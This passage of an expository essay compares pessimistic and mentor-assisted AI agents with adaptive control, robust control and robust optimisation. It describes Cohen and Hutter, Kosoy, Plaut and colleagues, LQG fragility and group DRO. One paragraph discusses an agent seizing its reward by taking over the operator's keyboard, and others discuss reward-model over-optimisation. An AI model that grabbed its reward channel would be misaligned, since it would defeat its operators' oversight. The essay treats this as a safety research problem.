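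The required pessimism can be extreme. If the doom model starts with a probability of one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent becomes confident in the true model. This helps, but if an event takes a long description, its doom model will still be much less probable than the true model.

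The theorem also applies to good events. If a disease is cured for the first time, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will almost certainly have left the decisive step to its mentor. The mentor might also take the decisive step towards something bad. In one of the paper's examples, a mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only ½. The agent learns to choose heads more often. However high β is, a statistician watching the choices will eventually become 99 per cent sure that the coin is biased, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. With β close enough to 1, the safety theorem implies that the agent almost certainly doesn't make the choice that finally convinces the statistician. Instead, the agent's choices bring the statistician close to 99 per cent, and one of the mentor's tosses provides the remaining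 evidence.

Cohen and Hutter hope that pessimism would also discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward, and they give an informal argument for this. Suppose an operator rewards the agent by typing in a number. The agent might believe that its reward measures the operator's satisfaction, or that it is whatever number someone types. Taking over the keyboard would earn a high reward only if the second belief is right, so a pessimistic agent that considers both gives this plan a low value.

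An agent that weighs every program a computer can run needs far more computation than any real machine can provide, and Cohen and Hutter offer a practical version only for very simple collections of models. Their definition judges a whole plan by a single worst model, but their approximate algorithm looks for the worst model afresh at each step, which is what rectangularity allows. The safety argument still holds, because the doom model gives zero reward at every step after E. But the algorithm can overstate the risk of ordinary plans, as in the tourist example.

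Cohen and Hutter cite the work on robust MDPs by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui, but object that these methods assume the agent already knows every transition probability to within some margin. To learn these probabilities, the agent would have to visit the failure states it is supposed to avoid. They also reject the assumption of a finite list of states, since an advanced agent may meet situations that no one listed. An operations researcher could answer the first objection by treating every result of an untried action as possible. The second is harder to answer, because the planner would still need to list the possible failures and their rewards in advance.

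Cohen and Hutter modeled their agent directly on an optimistic one that Hutter had designed with Peter Sunehag, which plans for the best case instead of the worst to encourage exploration. Cohen and Hutter mention a link to minimax in game theory, but do not cite Wald, Savage, or Gilboa and Schmeidler.

Their proofs assume that the true model is somewhere in the agent's collection. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy introduced on LessWrong in 2020, is meant for agents too small to contain a complete model of their world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, an agent might know that every second digit in a sequence is zero but not what determines the others. Its hypothesis can be the set of all distributions that fit this fact, and it can plan for the worst of them. Appel and Kosoy build openly on the older theory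 of imprecise probability, and their decision rule has the same form as Gilboa and Schmeidler's.

### Pessimism about estimates

In *offline reinforcement learning*, a program learns from a fixed record of past decisions and cannot try anything new. A common precaution is to rank options by a *lower confidence bound*, the lowest value plausible given the data. This is maximin with the confidence range as the uncertainty set. Suppose a shop earned £50 a week from one lamp over a long trial, with a margin of error of £2, and £70 from another in its only week on sale, with a margin of £30. The lower bounds are £48 and £40, so a pessimistic program stocks the first lamp.

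A short argument shows why this helps. Write Vᵢ for the estimated value of option i, μᵢ for its true value and bᵢ for its margin of error, so that Vᵢ and μᵢ differ by at most bᵢ. Let p be the option with the highest lower bound, and let * mark the option that is truly best. Then

μ_p ≥ V_p − b_p ≥ V_* − b_* ≥ μ_* − 2b_*

A pessimistic program loses at most twice the margin of error on the best option. A program that picks the highest estimate can lose the margin on the best option plus the margin on the option it picks, whose estimate may be the least certain of all. Like shrinkage, however, pessimism changes the choice only when some estimates are less reliable than others.

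Jin, Yang and Wang extended this result to decisions over time in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2021). The loss is at most twice the total uncertainty along the path the best policy would take, so the data need to cover good behaviour but not every possible mistake. Kumar and colleagues used a practical version in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which lowers the estimated values of actions that are rare in the data. This method often earned two to five times the return of earlier methods, especially on data from a mixture of behaviours.

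Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, applied pessimism to choosing among a language model's answers. Suppose the reward model's average squared error on the language model's ordinary answers is ε². If γ(a) is the original probability of answer a and P(a) is its probability after selection, a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) gives

expected overestimate ≤ ε × √(E_γ[(P/γ)²])

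For a 0.01-quantilizer, the square root is 10, so the reward model overrates its answers by at most 10ε on average. Huang and colleagues' algorithm balances a high proxy score against this kind of penalty. It gives each answer the probability

P(a) = γ(a) × max(0, (U(a) − λ)/η)

where U is the proxy score, η sets the degree of pessimism and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers that score below λ drop out, and above it the probability rises in proportion to the score. Because the scores have an upper limit, no answer can become more than a fixed number of times likelier, as with a quantilizer.

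The paper proves that best-of-n eventually over-optimises as n grows, whereas the pessimistic algorithm's guarantee does not get worse with more samples. The pessimistic algorithm also did better in experiments on a variety of tasks and models. Its guarantee still depends on the reward model's average error over ordinary answers, so it is weak if that error is large.

### When the worst case calls for a stronger response

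In 1994 Matthias Heger proposed a learning method that rates each action by its worst possible result. According to Cohen and Hutter, Chris Gaskett found in experiments in 2003 that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. If every route to work carries some risk of a fatal crash, for example, all routes have the same worst case, so the method cannot identify the safest. Gaskett proposed a milder version, which assumes that at each future step the agent will take the worst action with some probability and otherwise take the best.

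A moderate pessimist may not be cautious either, if caution means doing less. Economists have studied this question for central banks. Suppose a shock x pushes inflation above its target and the bank raises interest rates by r to offset it. The remaining miss is

y = x − (k + e)r + u

where k is the average effect of a rate rise, e is the bank's uncertainty about that effect and u is everything else that the bank can't foresee. William Brainard assumed in 1967 that the bank knows the probabilities and wants to minimise the average of y². If e and u are independent and average zero, and e has variance σ², this average is

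(x − kr)² + σ²r² + a constant

A larger response brings average inflation closer to the target but also makes inflation more variable. The best response is r = x/(k + σ²/k). With k = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the bank should make 80 per cent of the full correction, which reduces the avoidable loss from 0.25x² to 0.20x². Uncertainty about u doesn't change the best response, because it adds the same loss whatever the bank does.

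Brainard's result became a popular argument for gradual policy. Then Lars Hansen, Thomas Sargent and other economists borrowed worst-case methods from control engineering, and in early applications to monetary policy these methods led to recommendations to respond more strongly under uncertainty. Barlevy shows that the two sides reached different conclusions mostly because they studied different problems, not because one used averages and the other used worst cases.

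He first applies maximin to Brainard's own problem. Suppose the bank knows only that the effect of a rate rise lies in some range. If the range includes negative values, so that a rise might push inflation up, the bank should do nothing. If all the values are positive, it should act as if the effect were at the midpoint of the range, which balances the loss from doing too little against the loss from doing too much. With a range of 0.5 to 1.5, the worst-case planner makes the full correction, while Brainard's planner makes only 80 per cent of it when the standard deviation is 0.5. With a range of 0.5 to 1.1, the worst-case planner makes 125 per cent of the correction.

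The switch to doing nothing is also abrupt. If the effect could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1.99, the bank makes the full correction, but if the range is −0.01 to 2.01, it does nothing. With either range, the two policies have almost the same worst case, yet their results are very different if the effect is close to 1. Barlevy says this gives the method "a certain tail-wagging-the-dog aspect".

Sargent's example from 1999 concerns how long shocks last. In Barlevy's simplified version, a fraction ρ of each shock carries over to the next period, and the bank offsets a fraction a of the last shock before it sees the new one. The part of the loss that depends on a is proportional to

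(ρ − a)² / (1 − ρ²)

If the bank knew that ρ was 0.7, it would choose a = 0.7. If it knew only that ρ was between 0.5 and 0.9, it would choose about 0.77 under maximin, because underreacting to a long-lasting shock is worse than overreacting to a short one, as the misses last longer. But a planner who minimised the average loss, with even odds on 0.5 and 0.9, would choose 0.82, so the stronger response is not due to pessimism.

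In another example, based on work by Marc Giannoni in 2002, the central bank cares about both inflation and output. To reduce inflation, it has to push output below target, but it does not know how much output it must give up. The worst case is always the largest loss of output, so the bank plans for that. It therefore protects output more and lets inflation drift further from target. Whether this counts as caution depends on whether one looks at output or inflation.

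Barlevy concludes that the right response depends on whether acting or waiting risks larger losses. Planning for the average case and planning for the worst case both favour doing less when acting is riskier, and both can favour doing more when waiting is. The boundary of the uncertainty set is another problem, because the worst case often lies on it, while an almost identical model just outside is ignored. Hansen and Sargent also developed a version without a fixed boundary, in which any model can be chosen as the worst case, but the choice carries a penalty that grows with the model's distance from a benchmark.

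The same reasoning applies to a pessimistic AI agent. Suppose an agent runs an electricity grid, and some of its models predict that a fault will spread across the country unless it cuts off a city. If the worst outcomes in its models all come from waiting, an agent following maximin would cut off the city. Cohen and Hutter's agent would probably not do so if no one had ever cut off a city before and β were high enough to include a doom model, which would give this action a value of zero. No model can give waiting a lower value than that, so the agent would either wait or ask its mentor. If β were too low to include the doom model, the agent might cut off the city.

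## What goes wrong when a cautious agent also has to learn?

Brainard's central bank, which changes interest rates less when it is unsure of their effect, makes a single decision. A real bank sets rates repeatedly and can use each change to learn what the next one will do. If the bank changes rates less because it is uncertain, it also learns less and may stay uncertain. Control engineers met this problem in *adaptive control*, the design of controllers that learn about a system while they run it.

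Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control*, works through a simple case. Let y be the error, meaning how far the plant's output is from its target, and let u be the controller's action. Then

y(t+1) = y(t) + b·u(t) + e(t)

where e is random noise with variance σ² and b is the *gain*, the effect of one unit of action. A controller that knew b would choose u = −y/b, which cancels the error. This one has only an estimate b̂ with variance P.

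Under *certainty equivalence*, the controller acts as if the estimate were exact and chooses u = −y/b̂. A *cautious controller* minimises the expected squared error one step ahead, which is

(y + b̂u)² + Pu² + σ²

This is Brainard's problem in different notation, so the best action has the same form, u = −y × b̂/(b̂² + P). If b̂ is 0.2 and P is 1, the cautious controller applies a correction of 0.19 times the error, while a certainty-equivalent controller applies 5 times the error.

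The controller also learns more from larger actions. If the noise is normally distributed with variance σ², an action u changes the variance of the controller's estimate from P to P_new, where 1/P_new = 1/P + u²/σ². The table shows the results when the error and σ² are both 1.

| Size of corrective action | Expected squared error after one step, excluding noise | Remaining variance of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
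| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.19 (cautious) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1.64 | 0.50 |
| 5 (certainty equivalence) | 25.00 | 0.04 |

Caution is clearly better over a single step, but the cautious controller learns almost nothing, so it will be nearly as uncertain at the next step.

### How caution can switch a controller off

If the gain never changes, small amounts of learning add up and the cautious controller slowly recovers. But gains often drift, as when a valve wears or an aircraft climbs into thinner air, and drift adds to P at every step. Substituting the cautious action into the learning formula shows that one step reduces P by less than b̂²y²/σ², however large P is. In the example this limit is 0.04. If drift adds 0.05 per step, P rises, the next action is smaller, and the controller learns even less from it.

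Engineers call this *turn-off*. Jan Wieslander and Björn Wittenmark described it in 1971, and Wittenmark (1971) wrote a separate report on it, *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*. The controller may leave the plant alone until the error has grown large enough to trigger a strong action. If the estimate is exactly zero, the controller does nothing even when the error is large, so it never revises the estimate.

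In *Turn-off Reduction for the Cautious Regulator*, Sternby (1978) found that cautious control seems to work well in many cases but called turn-off a serious drawback. In the university lecture *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, Ritschel (2025) recommends cautious control for plants whose parameters are constant or nearly constant, and considers it unsuitable when they vary.

Pessimistic choice can stop learning in the same way. The pessimistic program in the earlier example stocks a well-tested £50 lamp instead of a barely tested one estimated at £70, which is sensible when the data are fixed. But if the program keeps choosing this way every week, it never stocks the second lamp and so never collects the sales data that would show whether that lamp really earns £70.

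Developers run a similar risk when they keep collecting people's preferences between a language model's own answers. If the language model avoids every answer whose score from the reward model is uncertain, people never compare those answers, and the scores stay uncertain. Showing people those answers would fix this, but people would also see more bad answers.

### Acting in order to learn

In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that an action can both steer the plant and provide information about it. He called control that takes both effects into account *dual control*. A dual controller minimises the total error over many steps, so it may accept a larger error now if what it learns will reduce later ones. In the table, an action of size 1 makes the next squared error 70 per cent larger than the cautious action does, but it halves the variance.

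The optimal dual controller treats its uncertainty as part of the state. For Åström's plant, the state consists of the error, the estimate and the estimate's variance, and Bellman's method gives the best action for each combination. At the last step, information has no further use, so the dual controller acts exactly like the cautious one. Earlier, it takes larger actions than the cautious controller when the estimate is poor and the error is moderate, but the two act almost alike when the error is already large. Åström simulated a dual controller on a plant whose gain varied tenfold and changed sign halfway through, and the controller had little difficulty controlling it.

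Computing the optimal policy is possible only for very small problems. With ten unknown parameters, the controller must track ten estimates and 55 variances and covariances. Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, therefore describes approximations, many of which start from a cautious controller and add some probing. Ritschel's remedies include a minimum size for every action, an upper limit on the uncertainty, an added test signal, and a bonus for learning. With one version of the bonus, the controller's action is b̂/(b̂² − ρP) times the error. Setting ρ to −1 gives cautious control, 0 gives certainty equivalence, and a positive value gives stronger actions than either. The formula breaks down when ρP reaches b̂², which in the example happens at ρ = 0.04, so it is hardest to use when the estimate is poor.

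*Dual control and prevention of the turn-off phenomenon* (Mookerjee, Bar-Shalom and Molusis, 1985) compared cautious and dual controllers on a simplified model of helicopter vibration.

A worst-case planner can still have reason to probe. In *Passive-Aggressive Learning and Control*, Ho, Matni and Doyle study a plant in which an opponent picks both the parameters, from a known set, and the disturbances, up to a fixed limit. If no single feedback rule can stabilise every plant in the set, then without learning the error grows forever in the worst case. Learning therefore improves the worst case, whereas the lamp shop owner's worst case was the same with or without the survey. Ho and colleagues' controller learns very little near the target. Once the error has stayed above a set size for two steps, the controller is guaranteed to have learned enough to stabilise the plant, because it applies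 feedback of alternating sign. It therefore avoids permanent turn-off, but it learns little until things have started to go wrong. The proofs cover plants with a single state variable.

### What adaptive control learned in practice

Most working adaptive controllers use certainty equivalence, and some do better than their designers had reason to expect. In 1973 Åström and Wittenmark analysed a *self-tuning regulator* that fits a one-parameter model to a plant with three unknown parameters. They found that if the estimate settles, the resulting controller is the best possible, even though the model is wrong.

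But a controller that is working well may produce data that contain little information about the plant. Suppose the output follows y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + e(t), and the controller always applies u = −0.5y. Then y(t+1) = (a − 0.5b)·y(t) + e(t), so the data determine only the combination a − 0.5b. If a and b are both 1, this combination equals 0.5. A plant with a = 0 and b = −1 fits the data equally well, although it responds to every action in the opposite direction.

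The controller can tell such plants apart only if the signals keep varying in enough independent ways, a condition engineers call *persistent excitation*. Without it, noise can push the estimates along the line of equally good fits, and the controller keeps adjusting its settings to match. Eventually it adopts a setting that makes the real plant unstable. The output then swings violently, which provides enough information to bring the estimates back to sensible values. The plant settles, and the drift begins again. This cycle is known as *bursting*, and a plant can run smoothly for a long time before the first burst.

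Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, reviews bursting and several other failures, along with their remedies. One is the unpredictable behaviour of the "MIT rule", an early method that adjusts parameters in whichever direction seems to reduce the squared error. Åström analysed slow adaptation and found that, when the controller adjusts a single gain, the rule moves it the wrong way if the plant's response lags the command by more than a quarter of a cycle.

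Anderson also discusses a counterexample by Charles Rohrs and colleagues, published in full in 1985, that was meant to disqualify all existing adaptive control algorithms. Their controller was designed for a simple plant, but the real plant also contained a part that reacted about fifteen times faster, of a kind engineers routinely leave out of their models. The controller set two numbers, a weight k_r on the command and a weight k on the measured output. The loop is stable for any positive k in the simple model, but in the real plant it becomes unstable once k exceeds about 17.

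When the command is constant, the output settles at the right level whenever k_r = k + 0.5. The intended values are k_r = 1.5 and k = 1, but 16.5 and 16 work just as well, so a constant command does not steer the controller towards one pair over the other. If a small oscillating disturbance is added, it appears in both the output and the error. The learning rule multiplies these together, so the product contains the square of the disturbance. Because a square is never negative, this term does not average out, and it slowly pushes k upwards until the loop becomes unstable.

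Stability proofs of the time did not cover this case because they assumed a model at least as complex as the real plant. Åström calls that assumption very restrictive, as almost all controllers rely on strongly simplified models. He also points out the paradox that a standard condition for proving an adaptive controller stable would let an engineer design a fixed robust controller, which needs no learning.

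By then, an adaptive controller had been involved in a fatal accident. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from thick air to the edge of space, where its control surfaces had far less effect. One of the three aircraft used a Honeywell system that raised its gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, then lowered it. Such a system normally settles at half the gain that would make the loop unstable, according to the lecture slides *Adaptive Control*.

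On 15 November 1967, after an electrical disturbance, this aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but the adaptive system then failed to lower its gain and drove the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft broke up, and Adams died. Adaptation was one of several causes, and Adams also seems to have misread an instrument. In 2010 Zachary Dydek, Anuradha Annaswamy and Eugene Lavretsky revisited the flight in simulation and found that a more modern adaptive design, based on stability theory, kept the aircraft under control. Their result suggests that the particular design was more at fault than adaptation itself, though a simulation cannot include dynamics that its builders don't know about.

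### How much caution does a linear system need?

Certainty equivalence has good theoretical support in well-behaved systems. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) studies systems with linear dynamics, random noise and a cost that grows with the square of the state and of the action. If the estimated parameters are off by at most ε, the cost under certainty equivalence exceeds that of the best controller by at most a constant times ε². For a controller designed to be robust to estimation errors, the best earlier bound on this excess was proportional to ε.

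Åström's plant shows why the loss can be so small. If the controller estimates the gain as 1 and it is really 1.1, its action overshoots and leaves a tenth of the error, with the sign reversed. This adds about 1 per cent to the average squared error. If the true gain is 1.01, the loss is about 0.01 per cent.

If the true gain is more than twice the estimate, each correction overshoots by more than the original error, so the swings grow. Mania and colleagues stress that certainty equivalence needs a much smaller estimation error ε than the robust controller does to guarantee stability. Caution is therefore most useful early, when the estimates are poor.

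Mania and colleagues show that a controller that learns as it goes can perform nearly optimally with just certainty equivalence and simple random exploration. Over T steps, the total loss grows roughly as √T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Elaborate dual control would add little in such a system. But these results assume that the cost function is known, the plant's parameters are fixed, and no exploratory action does permanent harm.

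### Mistakes that no one can undo

In 1983 Roger Nussbaum found a controller that can stabilise a simple plant without knowing whether the plant's gain is positive or negative. The controller tries larger and larger gains of alternating sign until one works. Åström warns that this can produce "quite violent control actions". The plant recovers from being pushed the wrong way, but an AI agent may not be able to recover from a wrong action.

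In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) uses the term *trap* for a situation from which an agent can never recover its long-term prospects. Kosoy's example has two possible worlds. In the first, action a earns a reward of 1 every time, while action b leads to a state with no reward ever again. In the second, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't safely find out. Dual control would not help, since the first informative action may lead into the trap.

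Kosoy's solution is to let the agent hand some decisions to an advisor. The advisor only has to avoid every trap and have at least a small probability ε of choosing a best long-term action in every state. The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves, and then proceeds as follows.

1. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and adopts the best policy for it.
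2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis that remains. If so, the action counts as safe and the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise it delegates and observes what the advisor does.
4. It updates its beliefs and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

This design avoids turn-off because the agent delegates when it is uncertain and learns from delegating. It delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about the advisor, so the advisor's choice tends to favour some hypotheses over others. Kosoy proves that each delegation yields, on average, information at least proportional to ηε. Since the agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, the expected number of delegations is at most proportional to ln N/(ηε). With ten hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 2,300, ignoring a constant factor.

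Over a horizon of H steps, the average loss per step shrinks as H to the power −1/4, and the number of delegations grows as H to the power 1/4. But the bound on the loss also grows as N to the power 1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. Even ignoring the other factors, the horizon must exceed N⁶ steps for the bound to be informative, which is a million steps for ten hypotheses. The proof also requires a finite number of states and a list of hypotheses that includes the true one. Kosoy credits the "ask for help" set-up to a 1997 thesis by Jeffery Clouse and compares the information argument to work on Thompson sampling, a method that acts on randomly drawn hypotheses. Kosoy's discussion of earlier work does not mention dual control, although both approaches weigh the information gained from an action against the loss it causes.

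Agents in the real world rarely see exactly the same state twice. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) therefore allow infinitely many states and assume that what an agent learns in one state carries over to similar ones, less reliably as the states become less alike. Their agent starts with no knowledge of its environment. It mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks a mentor for help when a situation is unlike anything it has seen. An AI surgeon might call on its supervising doctor. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and that the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero.

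This agent also escapes turn-off, because it asks a question when a situation is unfamiliar instead of doing nothing. The main drawback is how long it takes to learn. If n numbers describe each state, the total loss over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Constant factors aside, bringing the average loss per step down to 0.1 takes 10,000 steps when n is 1 and 10²² when n is 10. The agent is also only guaranteed to match the mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can outperform an advisor who is safe but mediocre. Plaut and colleagues compare their work with a wide range of research on learning, including Kosoy's, but that review does not mention dual control.

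Cohen and Hutter gave their pessimistic agent a mentor for the same reason. They note that pessimism discourages exploration, so the mentor has to explore. When the agent's pessimism is close to its maximum, the agent almost certainly never takes an action the mentor would never take. It can therefore learn which of the mentor's actions work best, but it won't try a better one that the mentor would never take. Cohen and Hutter cite Kosoy and several other "ask for help" methods, but no work on dual control.

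In dual control, the controller accepts worse performance in exchange for information. These AI designs instead use a mentor's time and attention, and all three papers prove that the agent will need this help less and less often. The proofs by Kosoy and by Plaut and colleagues assume that the environment follows fixed rules, which is also the condition under which a cautious controller recovers from turn-off. If the rules keep drifting, what the mentor taught goes out of date, and an agent that has almost stopped asking for help may not notice.

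## Do robust objectives protect against the errors that matter?

An engineer can build a fixed controller that still works if the model of the system it controls is somewhat wrong, instead of one that learns about the system. In the 1970s, a leading way to design a fixed controller was to calculate the optimal one for the model, but no one knew how much model error such controllers could always tolerate. In *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, Doyle (1978) showed with a counterexample that they are not guaranteed to tolerate any error, however small.

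### Optimal for the model, fragile on the plant

LQG stands for *linear-quadratic-Gaussian*. As in the systems that Mania and colleagues studied, the plant is linear, the cost is quadratic, and the noise is normally distributed. The optimal controller has two parts. A *Kalman filter* estimates the plant's state from noisy measurements, and a feedback rule multiplies the estimates by fixed numbers to get the action.

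If the controller can measure the whole state directly, it needs no filter. Michael Safonov and Michael Athans showed in 1977 that the loop then stays stable even if the actuator, the device that carries out the commands, is many times stronger than the model assumes, or only a little more than half as strong. Doyle's example shows that adding the filter can destroy this tolerance. The plant has two states:

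- dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
- dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

u is the controller's action and w is random noise of intensity σ. If the controller does nothing, both states grow exponentially. The controller can measure only x₁, with some error, and must keep the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u² as low as possible. The optimal action is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter that estimates the states corrects both estimates in proportion to d = 2 + √(4 + σ) whenever the measurement differs from its prediction.

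Now suppose that the real actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes. The loop becomes unstable if

m > 1 + 1/(df)

When q and σ are both 60, d and f are both 10, and an actuator just over 1 per cent too strong makes the system unstable. When q and σ are both 10,000, an excess of 0.01 per cent is enough. The filter uses the model to predict the effect of each command. If the actuator is stronger than the model assumes, the filter attributes the extra movement to a disturbance that never happened, and the controller reacts to it. Larger values of d and f amplify this error.

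LQG methods are now common in industry, often as part of software that replans several steps ahead, yet engineers seldom mention this problem. One likely reason is that Doyle's noise model is unusual, because the same disturbance affects both states at once. With that model the controller is always fragile, and even as q and σ approach zero, it tolerates an actuator only 6.25 per cent too strong. If the designer instead assumes that the noise enters only where the control does, and pretends that it is enormous, the loop can tolerate an actuator about half as strong or six times as strong, but the filter is no longer optimal for the real noise. Doyle had suggested adding such fictitious noise as a promising remedy.

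Reinforcement learning can produce the same fragile controller. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning*, studied a version of Doyle's plant that a computer controls in discrete steps. The optimal controller tolerates an actuator at most 0.07 per cent too strong or 2 per cent too weak. Seiler (2019), in *Robust Control*, points out that a reinforcement-learning program with unlimited data will converge to this controller because it earns the highest reward. Adding noise during training made the margins smaller, and so did changing the reward to penalise errors more or effort less. Randomly varying the actuator's strength during training helped, because training then included the kind of error the controller had to tolerate.

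### Controllers for a whole set of plants

In 1981 George Zames proposed what became *H-infinity control*. LQG design minimises an average over all frequencies of disturbance, whereas H-infinity design minimises the worst peak. Write L for the combined response of the plant and controller at a given frequency, and define

S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L)

S is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance at that frequency, so a value below 1 means feedback helps. T shows how strongly the loop responds to errors in the model. Suppose the real plant's response can differ from the model's by a fraction of up to W, which may vary with frequency. The loop stays stable for all such plants if W × |T| is below 1 at every frequency and the errors don't add new instabilities of their own. In Doyle's example with q and σ at 60, T is −100 for constant signals, which is why an error of 1 per cent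 can destabilise the loop. An H-infinity designer would look for a controller with a much lower peak in |T|.

Engineers usually let W grow with frequency because their models are less accurate at high frequencies. Seiler illustrates this with motor measurements that match a simple model at low frequencies but scatter away from it at high ones. He adds that even very detailed models leave out some of the plant's behaviour, so varying their known parameters doesn't account for all of their error.

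A single limit W can be too pessimistic, because it allows combinations of errors that no real plant would have. In 1982 Doyle introduced the *structured singular value*, μ, which keeps errors from different sources separate. The smallest combination of errors that destabilises the loop has size 1/μ. The engineer can also record that one unknown appears in several places, as the share of tourists did in the lamp shop. In Seiler's example, one parameter lies between 0.8 and 1.1, another between 1.7 and 2.6, and the actuator has some unmodelled behaviour. Standard software then searches for the smallest combination of these errors that makes the loop unstable.

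### The limit that no controller escapes

The amplifier designer Hendrik Bode published a result in 1945 that restricts every linear controller. If the loop's response dies away fast enough at high frequencies, then

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × Σ Re(p)

where the integral runs over all frequencies ω from zero upwards, and the sum runs over the loop's unstable modes p, each of which grows at the rate Re(p). If the plant and controller are stable by themselves, the right-hand side is zero. An engineer who makes S smaller at some frequencies must then accept a larger S at others.

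Stein (2003), in the lecture *Respect the Unstable*, compares the control designer to a ditch digger who can move dirt but never get rid of it. In theory, the designer could spread the dirt thinly over an infinite range of frequencies, but a real loop behaves as designed only up to some hardware-dependent limit Ω, so all the dirt has to fit below Ω. For a plant with one unstable mode p, the smallest peak in |S| that the designer can achieve over this range is exp(πp/Ω).

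Stein applies this to balancing a stick on one hand. A stick of length ℓ falls at a rate p = √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and people can react up to about 2 cycles per second. |S| is about 2 for a one-metre stick and about 12 for a 10-centimetre stick. With the shorter stick, an error of roughly 8 per cent in the loop's response can make it fall. A better control law can't fix this, but faster reactions would. Stein's more serious examples include the Swedish Gripen fighter, an unstable aircraft whose prototype crashed on landing in 1989. He warns that modern design methods, including H-infinity, can hide Bode's limit but can't remove it.

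Bode's theorem shows why control engineers, when told that a design is robust, ask where it has become worse. But the theorem is about linear feedback loops, so it doesn't show that a robustly trained language model must become fragile somewhere else.

### What robustness costs a planner

Operations researchers usually deal with plans rather than feedback loops, but they also have to decide which errors to guard against. In 1973 Allen Soyster showed how to solve a linear programme so that the plan satisfies its constraints even if all the uncertain numbers take their worst values at once. This can be very expensive. If a plan has 100 costs, and each may differ from its estimate by up to 0.1, the planner has to set aside a reserve of 10.

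If the errors are independent and evenly spread between −0.1 and 0.1, they mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.58 and exceeds 1.8 about once in a thousand times. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim therefore gave the planner an *uncertainty budget*, Γ, in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). The plan must protect against any Γ of the costs taking their worst values while the rest are as estimated. Setting Γ to 0 ignores the uncertainty, and setting it to 100 gives Soyster's plan. The problem remains a linear programme, so it's still easy to solve. The *price of robustness* is how much the planner gives up for this protection.

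Bertsimas and Sim also proved that if the errors are independent and symmetric, the chance that their total exceeds the reserve is at most exp(−Γ²/2n), where n is the number of uncertain costs. To keep that chance below one in a thousand, the planner needs Γ = 38 and a reserve of 3.8. This is more than 1.8 because the guarantee holds for every symmetric distribution, including one where each cost is always off by the full 0.1, up or down.

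The saving depends on the costs varying independently. If all 100 follow the price of fuel, they can all rise by 0.1 together, for a total increase of 10. If the fuel effect is evenly spread between −0.1 and 0.1, the total increase exceeds 1.8 in 41 per cent of cases and 3.8 in 31 per cent. Even a small shared effect raises the risk. If fuel accounts for a tenth of each cost's possible error and the rest is independent, the chance of exceeding 1.8 rises from 0.1 to about 0.7 per cent, and if fuel accounts for a fifth, it rises to about 7.5 per cent.

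*Distributionally robust optimisation* guards against errors in the probabilities instead. Herbert Scarf published an early example in 1958, about a shopkeeper who knows only the mean and standard deviation of demand. Scarf looked for the order with the best average profit under the least favourable distribution that fits these two numbers. For the lamp shop, where demand has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, his formula gives

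4 + (2/2) × (√(4/1) − √(1/4)) = 5.5 lamps

where £4 is the profit from a sale and £1 is the cost of storing an unsold lamp. In practice the owner would stock six and be sure of averaging about £12 a day, whatever the shape of the distribution. But if the mean itself is wrong, the guarantee fails. With exactly two customers every day, six lamps earn £4.

Later versions include all distributions within some distance of the recorded data. If that distance is the KL divergence, the worst case can only shift weight among outcomes already in the data. The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another, so the worst case can also include unrecorded outcomes close to recorded ones.

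Parrilo's (2019) lecture slides for a machine learning course, *(Robust) Control Theory Fundamentals*, date robust control to the 1980s, robust optimisation to the 1990s and robust machine learning to about 2015. The next slide quotes Marx's remark about history repeating itself, "first as tragedy, second as farce".

### Training for the worst-off group

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2020, divides the training data into groups and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

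minimise over θ the maximum over ω of Σ ω_g × loss_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and the weights ω_g sum to 1. During training, the algorithm moves weight towards the groups with the highest loss. Suppose a network learns to tell waterbirds from land birds using photographs in which most waterbirds appear over water. It can score well on average by relying on the background, but will then fail on waterbirds photographed on land. Treating these photographs as a separate group counteracts the shortcut.

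Sagawa and colleagues found that the method barely helped large networks without strong regularisation, such as stopping training early. A large network can fit every training example perfectly, so every group has a training loss near zero and there is no worst group to improve. With strong regularisation, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points.

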